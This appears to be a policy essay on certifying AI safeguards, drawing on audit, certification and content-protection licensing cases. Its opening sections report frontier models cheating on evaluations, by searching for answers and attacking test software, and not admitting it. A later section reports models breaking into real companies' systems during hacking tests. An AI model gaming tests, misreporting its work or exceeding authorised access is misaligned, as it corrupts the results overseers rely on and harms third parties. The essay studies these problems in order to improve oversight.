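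Some models try to pass tests by breaking the rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), testers asked models to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set limits. The Decoder reported that all five models tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Some searched the internet for the answer, and others attacked the software that ran the test. These figures are lower bounds, since AISI's automated monitor may have missed some attempts.

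Asking the models about their cheating helped little. When AISI asked what they had done, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI has people read the records before it publishes a capability result, but worries that evaluators working quickly may not be able to do this properly.

A model that cheats on a test can make the result almost meaningless. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. When METR counted each attempt to cheat as a failure, it got 11.3 hours. When it left those attempts out, it got 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers robust. It still concluded that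 the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Time horizons measure capability, but robustness testers face similar scoring choices. If a model appears to explain how to make a poison but gets the chemistry wrong, one certifier might count this as a safeguard failure and another might not. Certifiers could choose a scoring rule before testing, and publish the result under each plausible rule when the choice greatly affects the result.

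A test can itself be faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks, which rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. The faulty checks lowered scores and the leaked problems raised them, so no simple adjustment could correct them. Thousands of programmers had been able to inspect this benchmark. A certifier's private list of attacks would be harder for developers to train on, but outsiders would have less chance of finding its mistakes.

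### How soon a certificate goes out of date

Even a perfect test describes the system only as it was on the day. Suppose that material updates, meaning changes that could affect the result, arrive at random at an average rate of λ per month, and that a certificate lasts T months. The chance that no update has arrived by time t is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole term gives the expected share of the term during which the certificate still describes the running system:

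(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

If the system is updated once a month and the certificate lasts a year, λT is 12 and the share is about 8%. On average, the certificate describes the deployed system for the first month and an earlier version for the other eleven.

| Length of certificate | One update a month | One every six months | One a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8% | 43% | 63% |
| 3 months | 32% | 79% | 88% |
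| 1 month | 63% | 92% | 96% |

Shorter certificates help, but if a system is updated once a month, the certifier would have to retest it about every six and a half days for the tested version to be the one in use 90% of the time. With the quarterly tests that AIUC-1 requires, the figure would be about 32%.

These percentages do not measure how often the certificate is wrong about safety, because an update can improve a system. Compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol improved on one kind of request and got worse on another, and a buyer could not have predicted either change from last year's certificate. In OpenAI's tests of the model without its filters, the share of safe answers rose from 92.8% to 98.1% for cybersecurity requests drawn from real use and fell from 95.8% to 94.3% for severe biological requests.

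A new attack can also make a certificate out of date, even if the system hasn't changed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If important new attacks arrive at random, once every two months on average, a one-year certificate for an unchanged system is current for about 17% of its term. If the system is also updated monthly, the figure falls below 6%.

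### What should trigger a new test

Retesting everything after every change would be expensive and would discourage repairs. OpenAI repeatedly fixed GPT-5.6's safeguards during testing and says it will continue to do so. If each repair cancelled the certificate, a certified developer would have a reason to leave a known weakness unfixed until the next annual review.

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state in advance which changes require a new evaluation. They point to aviation, where an organisation must apply for an amended approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. They acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on an equivalent threshold for AI, where updates are more frequent and may change behaviour subtly or gradually.

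A workable rule would probably match the test to the change. If the shop reworded its assistant's greeting, the certifier could rerun a few thousand automated requests overnight. If it changed the filter, the certifier could also rerun every attack that had worked before. If it switched to a new model or connected another database, experts would need to attack the whole system again. An actual leak or a newly published attack should trigger a test even if the shop had changed nothing. After an urgent repair, the shop could publish a note saying that the certifier had not yet checked the repair.

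However, the certifier has to learn about the change. The shop may not know that its supplier has altered the model, so the supplier would have to tell the shop or the certifier. Continuous monitoring can catch some unannounced changes. For example, if the certifier sent 100 hidden test requests a day and an update raised the leak rate from zero to 1%, the certifier would have a 63% chance of seeing a leak on the first day. At a rate of 0.1%, the first leak would take ten days to appear on average.

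Monitoring real conversations would provide far more data, but software would have to identify the successful attacks. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitoring system detected 94.8% of the high-risk biological cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cyber cases. A certifier who used the same system to count failures would miss any attacks it failed to detect. The certifier would need a separate detector, or people to read a random sample of conversations, which would raise privacy problems.

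### Hosted services and released weights

All these remedies work only if someone can still change the system. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can repair the filter, ban an attacker's account or take the model offline. If a certifier withdraws the certificate, the host can stop serving the certified version the same day.

Some developers instead release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. AISI found that people can cheaply remove the refusals such a model has learned and switch off any separate monitor. The developer cannot repair copies that other people hold. Withdrawing the certificate would warn new users, but anyone who wanted the model for its weaknesses could keep it.

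A certifier could still usefully assess released weights by testing what the model can do after a determined expert has removed its safeguards. If the model cannot help with a biological weapon even then, the safeguards matter less. Developers may be able to create such models by removing dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this worked well for models of proteins, but that users might be able to undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further after downloading the weights. The certificate would therefore need to state how much fine-tuning the tester had tried, and better fine-tuning methods could later make it obsolete.

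The shop could also run a downloaded model on its own computers, behind its own filter. A certifier could treat that assistant like any other hosted service, because customers reach the model only through the shop. The certificate would cover only the shop's installation.

Models that anyone can download also limit the value of certificates for hosted ones. AISI reports that, according to outside data, the best open models trail the best proprietary ones by only four to eight months. A certificate showing that a hosted model resists requests for weapons advice may therefore protect the public for less than a year, until criminals can download an equally capable model with no working safeguards. The shop's certificate would stay useful for longer, since downloading a model does not give a thief the shop's customer database.

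## Whether certifiers paid by developers can be relied on

A certifier that finds a way past a client's safeguards must fail the client, and may lose money as a result. Suppose two certifiers each charge $20,000 to test an online shop's assistant. One fails 40% of applicants and the other fails 5%, but their badges look equally good to customers. A shop with doubts about its filter will choose the lenient certifier. A shop with a sound filter may do the same, since it gains nothing from a harder test, so the strict certifier could run out of clients even if all its verdicts are correct.

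The certifier is tempted to be lenient even if it charges the same fee for a pass and a failure. If 90% of the shops that pass return the next year, but only 30% of those that fail, a pass brings the certifier $12,000 more in expected income. The shop's customers would prefer a strict certifier, but they don't choose or pay the certifier.

A certifier can be lenient without lying, by trying easier attacks, stopping a day early or accepting the developer's assurance that a leak was a one-off. It may not even notice its own leniency. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite earlier work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. In every audit market these researchers know of, the audited party hires the auditor directly.

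Concern for their reputation could discourage certifiers from being lenient, because a badge loses its value once people learn that anyone can get it. Credit ratings offer some evidence on how strong this effect is, since bond issuers pay some rating agencies and investors pay others. One study cited by Duflo and colleagues compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

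### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether reform works comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's water and air, and reports to the state regulator.

The scheme had strict rules. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

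Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in a trial of 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. They chose 233 plants at random for the reform and left the other 240 to hire and pay auditors as before. Each reformed plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

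In the second year, the researchers also linked pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the plants that had hired their own auditors, who did not know anyone would check. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for airborne dust at these plants were above the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors' readings clustered between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention.

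| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per audit, in rupees | 24,000 on average | 45,000 on average |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The reform therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Better auditors in the reformed group cannot explain this, because some audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

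Pollution also fell at the reformed plants. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 0.5% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the researchers could not confirm any fall in air pollution.

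The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report on a weak AI safeguard would probably change little if nobody acted on it.

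### What caused the improvement

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every reformed plant got all of it. The results don't show whether random assignment would have worked without the central fund, or whether the fund would have worked without the repeat checks.

There is weaker evidence about two of the parts. When accuracy pay began, the pollution auditors reported at reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so another change that year could explain the rise. They also found tentative signs that, after the engineers had recently checked auditors' work, those auditors became more accurate at plants that had hired them.

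Higher pay probably did little by itself. Audit firms that worked in both groups received the extra income but still underreported pollution at the plants that had hired them. Duflo and colleagues think unmonitored auditors would have kept the extra money or returned some of it to their clients.

Both groups faced the three-year limit and the threat of being struck off, so neither rule can explain the difference. The rules failed to prevent false reports in nearly three readings out of ten. Nobody tested the system without them, so they may have done some good, but they were clearly not enough.

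One part of the package, the bonus for agreeing with the checkers, would be hard to copy in AI certification. Two engineers who measure the same chimney with the same instrument should get similar results, but two teams of hackers who attack the same filter may honestly disagree because one thinks of an attack that the other missed. A bonus for agreement might lead certifiers to settle on the same well-known attacks.

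A checker could avoid this by rerunning the attacks in the certifier's records to see whether the certifier had really tried them, and by separately trying its own attacks on many of the certifier's clients to see how often the certifier had missed a weak filter. Suppose a careful certifier misses one weak filter in five. Out of 20 weak filters it had tested, it would miss about four on average, and would miss 12 or more in only about one in 10,000 such reviews. A certifier that missed 12 or more is therefore almost certainly careless or dishonest.

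### Who seeks a certificate

A voluntary certificate can also mislead people because of who applies for it. Adverse selection occurs when an offer mainly attracts people whose hidden qualities make them a bad risk, as when people who expect to fall ill buy the most health insurance. A website that sends spam may gain more from a badge of trustworthiness than an honest site that visitors already trust. If the certifier hardly checks applicants, the spammer will apply and get the badge.

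In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for this effect among roughly half a million popular websites. He compared sites that held a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy, with sites that did not. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave a different email address to each sign-up form, counted the junk mail that arrived, and installed the programs each site offered to scan them for spyware.

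By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5%). The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads and could therefore fail more of the tests.

A seal should increase a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

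For the seal to be evidence that a site is trustworthy, trustworthy sites must be more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's figures, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

Bad sites may have been just as bad before they applied for the seal, so the seal did not necessarily make any site worse. Edelman blames lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own descriptions of their practices, charged them up to $7,999 a year and reported withdrawing only two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

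TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes before being certified. This shows that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that it excluded the worst sites. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe certified privacy practices, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. For the same reason, a shop's customers would probably not notice that a "certified robust" badge covered only weapons advice.

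BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, did better. Only three of the 287 sites with its privacy seal were untrustworthy, though these numbers are too small to be confident that the seal was a good sign of trustworthiness. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, built up a backlog and eventually closed the privacy scheme to new applicants. TRUSTe certified far more sites, including some known for installing advertising software without consent.

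### Implants and aircraft

TRUSTe's seal was voluntary, but compulsory certification can fail too. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, could not sell its breast implants in Europe until a notified body approved its quality system. PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, which approved the system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. PIP began using an unapproved gel in October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation. French health inspectors discovered this after a two-day visit in March 2010.

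The fraud had left traces in PIP's accounts. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November of that year and did not notice the mismatch.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) gives the certifier's side. The rules required TÜV to verify PIP's procedures but not to test finished implants, PIP systematically hid the evidence, and the criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. TÜV also argued in court that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. If so, even a certifier that monitored failures would have seen nothing unusual for about seven years.

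The courts took a long time to decide who was responsible. A French court found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it in 2015. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to pay back their damages. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but must take all necessary steps if there are signs that a device may break the rules.

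France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the 2015 decision in 2018. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) explains that the court considered TÜV at fault for not reviewing the records of raw materials. In 2021, an appeals court ruled against TÜV in another case and, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), ordered it to pay each plaintiff €3,000. The Cour de cassation agreed in 2023 that the mismatch was an obvious anomaly that justified a surprise visit. But it set aside part of the ruling because the appeals court had blamed TÜV for the certification of implants from April 2001, before the fraud began.

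The first final awards came in January 2026, when a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to compensate 371 women. Their lawyer said the awards ranged from €6,000 to €47,000 each, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

An AI certifier could make the same mistake by reading a shop's rules for its filter without checking that the filter is running. An easy equivalent of comparing purchases with output is to compare the number of replies the assistant sent with the number the filter examined. If the assistant sent 20,000 replies last month and the filter examined 3,000, something is wrong, and the certifier can discover it without attacking the assistant.

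The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved companies appoint employees to do much of its certification work. For the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing paid these employees and the FAA supervised them.

The 737 MAX had new software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

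The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) described how the delegation had failed. Of the delegates who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure. Some delegates knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to the software in a simulator, with results he called catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

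The FAA has used delegates for decades while flying has become much safer, so delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. Delegation is risky when the regulator knows too little to notice what the delegates leave out. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve delegates individually and by making it unlawful for managers to interfere with their work, but it still allowed manufacturers to pay them.

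### Competence: the Irregular tests

An honest certifier can still make serious mistakes. In 2026, models from several leading developers entered real companies' computer systems during tests run by Irregular, a Tel Aviv firm that developers hire to measure how well their models can hack. Irregular doesn't issue certificates, but a robustness certifier would need many of the same skills.

On 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, the cybersecurity firm Irregular had asked the model to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In the other two cases, it found login details in public online repositories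 and used them.

TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice-president, as saying that Gemini had believed all three sites were part of the test. She added that Google had made sure the three companies knew. Google says the model stopped on its own each time and did no harm.

Meta had already disclosed that one of its models breached a company during an Irregular test. Meta said the model had not escaped from a secure environment or carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). OpenAI reported a similar case. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents connected with Irregular's environment. It later found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, in records that its first search had missed.

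Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the incidents to one test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name and, when they checked it, missed that it matched a real internet domain. The test environment was also connected to the internet by mistake, so some models attacked the real site. Irregular attributes the name clash to human error. It says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says it has fixed the problem and expanded its manual review of what models do.

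A rate of one incident in 10,000 simulations is still a concern, because Irregular typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At exactly that rate, 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to finish, which leaves little time to read the records.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security experts who found this account inadequate. It gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that it also gave no dates and nothing that an outsider could check. He also thought it offered conflicting explanations for the name clash. If the clash existed from the start, Irregular's initial check failed, but if someone registered the domain later, Irregular needed to repeat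 the check before each run.

Nobody had a financial reason to want these break-ins, and paying Irregular differently would not have disconnected the test from the internet. But payment may have affected what the public learned. Irregular told the developers in late July, but Google felt it did not have to disclose its case, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Irregular wrote that it timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", yet it published before outsiders knew about Gemini's case. A reader would have concluded that only three developers were involved.

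### Testing the remedies

Assigning certifiers to companies would most directly address the temptation to pick a lenient one. In Gujarat, assignment was part of a package of audit reforms that worked, and the researchers had dozens of audit firms to choose from. Few firms can test the most capable AI models for dangerous hacking skills, and four competing developers had used the same one, Irregular. An authority that assigned certifiers to those developers at random might often pick the same firm or an unqualified one. It would have more firms to choose from for customer-service assistants, which are easier to test.

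Assignment also has a drawback when a certifier must spend weeks learning how a client's system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complex fields could stay with a client for longer than a year. The certifier would then keep its knowledge of the system, and the client still could not replace the certifier for being strict.

A pooled fund stops the client from using payment as a threat. The Gujarat researchers raised the money themselves, so they did not test whether companies would accept a levy. If a repeat check costs half as much as the original test and the authority repeats one test in five, the levy needs to be only 10% higher than the ordinary fee.

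The case for rotating certifiers is weaker. Gujarat already required rotation when auditors were falsifying more than a quarter of readings, and a certifier that loses one client after three years still wants to attract the next. Rotation also makes each new certifier start from scratch. A new certifier might notice something the previous one had stopped looking for, but a second certifier could do that in a repeat check without replacing the first.

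Repeat checks would probably help most with dishonesty, if the penalties are large enough. Suppose a false pass earns a certifier $12,000 in future business, checkers retest one client in five, and a retest exposes a weak filter half the time. The certifier then has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so a false pass is profitable unless the penalty exceeds $120,000. A small certifier might not be able to pay that, but losing its accreditation could cost it as much.

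To catch mistakes like Irregular's, the checkers would have to examine the test environment as well as the results. They could confirm that the environment has no internet connection, or that a monitor blocks every address outside the test. Irregular's clients had access to records of what their models did, and at least one client found the problem only when it later searched them.

Liability gives certifiers a reason to be honest and competent, since victims can sue over carelessness as well as deceit. Edelman proposed that certifiers such as TRUSTe should pay when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. TRUSTe's terms told visitors not to rely on its certificates. The PIP rulings show that courts can hold a certifier liable to people it has no contract with. CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* adds that the manufacturer's fraud is not necessarily a defence for the certifier if a thorough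 inspection could have uncovered it.

However, the women in the Toulon case received final awards more than 15 years after the fraud came to light. A certifier's managers may care little about damages that their company will pay after they retire. TÜV is also large enough to pay, whereas a small AI certifier might go bankrupt after its first serious mistake. Liability would therefore protect few victims unless certifiers had to carry insurance. Heavy liability could also lead certifiers to word their certificates so narrowly that nobody could hold them responsible.

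### California's fee rule

Under SB 813, California's designated auditors may charge their clients market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. A client therefore cannot offer $20,000 for a pass and nothing for a failure. But a pass is still worth $12,000 to the auditor in repeat business, because each year's fee can be the same whatever the auditor finds.

Market rates are also a poor guide to what a good audit costs. In Gujarat, the market rate was well below the cost of taking the measurements, because many plants wanted a clean report and did not care how they got it. If most of California's clients want the same, the market rate there could be the price of a low-effort audit.

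California can remove auditors who make false statements, but Gujarat's regulator could do that too. The threat of removal works only if someone discovers them. California's auditors need not include their findings about particular systems in their annual reports, so the state will have little to compare with a repeat test unless it asks for more.

Assigned auditors and a compulsory levy would be hard to add to SB 813, because companies that disliked either could choose not to hire an auditor. A voluntary scheme also risks the adverse selection that Edelman found. An audit can help a company defend itself in court, and the companies with the weakest safeguards have the most reason to fear lawsuits. They may therefore be the most eager to hire an auditor and the most likely to look for a lenient one.

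## How content-protection licensing certifies robustness

A film studio relies on the makers of televisions and disc players to protect its films from owners who may want to copy them. The studio encrypts the film, but a player has to decrypt it to show it, so every player contains both a key and a perfect, unencrypted copy. The owner can open the case and look for them for as long as she likes.

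Film, electronics and computer companies formed a voluntary group to work on content protection in 1996, after suggestions from the US Congress, according to DTLA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. DTLA licenses one of the resulting systems, DTCP, which five companies created by merging their proposals.

Encryption alone could not protect films, because a careless manufacturer might leave the key where anyone could read it. Manufacturers therefore have to sign a licence that governs what a device may do with a film and how hard the device must be to break. A manufacturer that refuses gets no keys, so its televisions cannot show protected films. The licence, rules, tests and penalties make up a compliance and robustness regime, in which the robustness rules cover resistance to attack.

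### From licence to certificate

*Digital Video Broadcasting (DVB); Content Protection and Copy Management (DVB-CPCM); Part 13* (2011), a report from the European standards body ETSI, explains how a licensing regime would certify robustness for CPCM. CPCM protects films and programmes as they move between devices in a home.

ETSI distinguishes conformance from compliance. A device conforms if it meets the technical specification, which ensures that it works and can exchange films with other devices. It complies if it also meets the regime's rules, including the robustness rules. Suppose a company builds a television that receives, decrypts and displays films as the specification requires. To help its repair engineers, the company adds a hidden menu that copies the decrypted film to a USB stick. The television still conforms, but studios would not want their films on it because anyone who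 found the menu could copy them.

A licensing regime starts with a compliance body, which writes the rules and issues the licences. The body can require anything from no tamper resistance to the best available, but studios and manufacturers both have to accept the rules. ETSI points out that most studios might reject rules that offered no protection, while only a handful of manufacturers might accept rules that required state-of-the-art security.

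The manufacturer takes out a licence and checks its television against the specification and then against the regime's rules. The compliance body decides whether a laboratory must test the television or the manufacturer can certify it itself, perhaps by completing a checklist and signing a declaration. If the television passes, the compliance body notifies a certificate authority, which issues a digital certificate for the manufacturer to build into the device. The regime typically also specifies which later design changes require new certification.

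Other devices read this certificate. Before a set-top box sends a film to the television, it checks that the television has a valid certificate the compliance body has not revoked. If the check fails, the film does not play. Unlike a badge on a shop's website, which a customer has to notice and understand, the certificate works even if the television's owner does not know it exists.

The compliance body also needs some power over companies that haven't signed an agreement with it. ETSI's solution is for the body to license a patented technology that a device needs to be compliant, but not to conform to the specification. Anyone can then build to the specification without joining a regime, but the body can sue a manufacturer that uses the patented technology without a licence to get at protected films. ETSI adds that the body must enforce its rules uniformly, or manufacturers that obey them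 will lose out to those that don't.

CPCM seems to have remained a design, and no compliance body is known to have licensed CPCM devices for sale. The regimes that did go into use have the same basic parts, and their contracts show how the parties settled the details.

### How hard a device must be to break

HDCP encrypts the connection between a player or set-top box and a screen. DCP LLC, a subsidiary of Intel, licenses it for $15,000 a year plus a fee for keys, which comes to 1.5 cents a device for a manufacturer that orders a million. The robustness rules in DCP LLC's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) classify attackers by the tools they use. An addendum for the newer version, HDCP 2, sets stricter rules for core functions such as decrypting the video and handling the keys.

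| Attacker's tools | Examples | HDCP 1 | Core functions of HDCP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely available | Screwdrivers, soldering irons | Must not be enough | Must not be enough |
| Specialised, but sold at a reasonable price | Debuggers, memory-chip readers | Must not be enough | Must not be enough |
| Professional software | Programs for reverse engineering and penetration testing | May succeed "only with difficulty" | Must not be enough |
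| Professional hardware | Logic analysers, chip disassembly systems | May succeed "only with difficulty" | May succeed "only with difficulty" |

Like the points table in Common Criteria, these rules rate the attack a product should withstand, but they are much vaguer. The licence doesn't define "difficulty" in hours or "a reasonable price" in money, so two honest engineers could disagree about whether the same television complies. The rules also exclude attacks that use devices designed specifically to defeat HDCP, although DCP LLC may reconsider if many consumers start using such a device.

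Other requirements are easier to check. A device may not have a switch or service menu that defeats the protection. Its software must stop working if someone alters it. In HDCP 2, the core functions must also rely on security built into the hardware, so that an attacker who takes over the device's ordinary software still cannot read the keys.

Under its licence, DCP LLC provides HDCP "as is", with no assurance that it is immune to hacking.

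The rules also cover attacks that improve after a product goes on sale. Once a manufacturer learns of new circumstances that would have made its design fail, it has 18 months to stop distributing that design, though owners keep the televisions they have bought. This period is generous given that an attack can spread online in a day, but a manufacturer may need much of it to design, test and produce a new chip.

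DCP LLC can amend the rules, but it cannot make changes that materially raise the cost or complexity of implementing HDCP, so a large increase in security requires a new version and a new agreement. This limit protects manufacturers from growing demands after they have invested in a design.

### Stricter rules for 4K films

The major Hollywood studios got stricter robustness requirements when 4K video arrived. A 4K picture has four times as many pixels as ordinary high definition, so a pirated copy is a better substitute for the original. In 2013, MovieLabs, a research company the studios jointly own, published its Specification for Enhanced Content Protection. It called for devices to protect keys and decrypted video in hardware, to use HDCP 2.2 or later for connections to screens, and to keep an attacker who broke one device or film from being able to break the rest. It also called for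 watermarks that could identify the source of a leaked copy, and for third parties to certify that manufacturers had implemented the protection properly.

Each studio decides which parts of the specification to demand before it supplies a film, so the specification does not bind anyone by itself. But a manufacturer that wants 4K films from every studio has a strong reason to meet the strictest demands, and licensors developed versions to meet those demands.

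| Regime | What it protects | Version for 4K | How it cuts off a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDCP | The connection from a player to a screen | HDCP 2.2 and later | Films carry a list of revoked devices |
| DTCP | Films that move between devices in the home | DTCP2 | DTLA revokes the device's certificate |
| AACS | Films on Blu-ray discs | AACS 2, for Ultra HD Blu-ray | New discs carry key data that revoked players cannot use |
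| PlayReady | Mainly streamed films | Security level 3000 | The service refuses to send the film's key |

DTLA began licensing DTCP2 in 2017 for 4K, 8K and high-dynamic-range video, under an agreement separate from the one for the older DTCP and with additional compliance and robustness rules. The two systems can coexist but are not interoperable, according to DTLA's *DTCP and DTCP2*. Manufacturers must sign an agreement to build DTCP2 into their products, but studios can use it to protect their films without signing anything, according to DTLA's *DTCP2*.

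Microsoft's PlayReady puts a security level in each device's certificate. Level 2000 covers devices that protect keys mainly through software, and level 3000 requires a protected area of the hardware. A streaming service can send a film in 4K to a level 3000 television and in a lower resolution to a level 2000 laptop. Both owners can watch the film, and the studio risks its 4K copy only on the better-protected devices.

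AACS controls who gets keys. Under AACS LA's *AACS1 Adopter Agreement* (2022), only AACS LA or someone acting at its direction supplies device keys and certificates. Studios have a separate contract, AACS LA's *AACS Content Participant Agreement* (2021).

### Who checks the devices

A television with HDCP can go on sale without anyone outside the manufacturer having tested it. The manufacturer must carry out tests and analyses before release, but it chooses how. DCP LLC provides a checklist of 19 questions for a test engineer to answer. Some involve practical tests, such as searching the software for exposed keys, or changing a random byte of the program to confirm that it then fails to run. Others call for a description of a safeguard, which a manufacturer could write without testing anything.

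DCP LLC also has a compliance test, and its *A Note about Licensing and Compliance* "strongly" recommends the test for each hardware model or software version. Like the checklist, the test does not cover every requirement, and a manufacturer that passes can still be in breach.

A studio that suspects a television's content protection is weak can ask the manufacturer to send its design information to an independent expert. The manufacturer can refuse, and the studio may not treat the refusal as evidence of a fault. If the manufacturer agrees, the studio pays. Studios can request this only once for each model, unless the manufacturer changes the model to correct a problem.

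DTCP2 appears to have a similar arrangement, in which the content side pays the expert and the manufacturer can dispute the findings in any forum. This is based on a clause in *Common use of Inspection and Report Clause in Contracts* on Law Insider, a website that collects contract terms.

The studios hire the expert here, whereas in Gujarat the polluting plant hired its own auditor. Because the studios lose money if the expert overlooks a weakness, they have a reason to hire a strict one. The manufacturer has a say in the choice and can challenge the report, which helps protect it from an expert who is too strict. The scheme's main flaw is that a manufacturer with something to hide can decline.

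DCP LLC can buy a television in a shop and examine it without asking permission. The manufacturer must cooperate reasonably if DCP LLC asks for a sample, and must supply the service manual once for each model. But the licence does not allow DCP LLC to decompile the software, which is the first thing a pirate would do, so inspectors can find an exposed connector more easily than a badly hidden key.

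CI Plus is a European pay-TV regime that covers televisions and the modules that plug into them. CI Plus LLP's *CI Plus Interim License Agreement* requires each licensed product to meet the specification, the compliance rules and the robustness rules, and to have its own key and digital certificate.

Self-certification is cheap and lets manufacturers release products quickly. It makes sense if manufacturers are likely to be caught and penalized for false declarations. MovieLabs' call for outside certification suggests that the studios did not think self-certification was enough for their most valuable films.

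### What a breach costs

No one could easily prove how much money a studio lost because one model of television was too easy to break. The HDCP licence avoids the question by fixing the damages in advance:

| Material breach | What the manufacturer owes DCP LLC |
|---|---|
| Of the confidentiality rules | $1 million |
| Of the compliance or robustness rules | Its profits on the devices, but at least $1 million and at most $8 million |
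| Of any other term | Its profits on the devices, up to $8 million |

A breach is material only if it has caused or is likely to cause commercially significant harm to HDCP's users, or threatens the security of the system. A series of closely related events counts as one breach.

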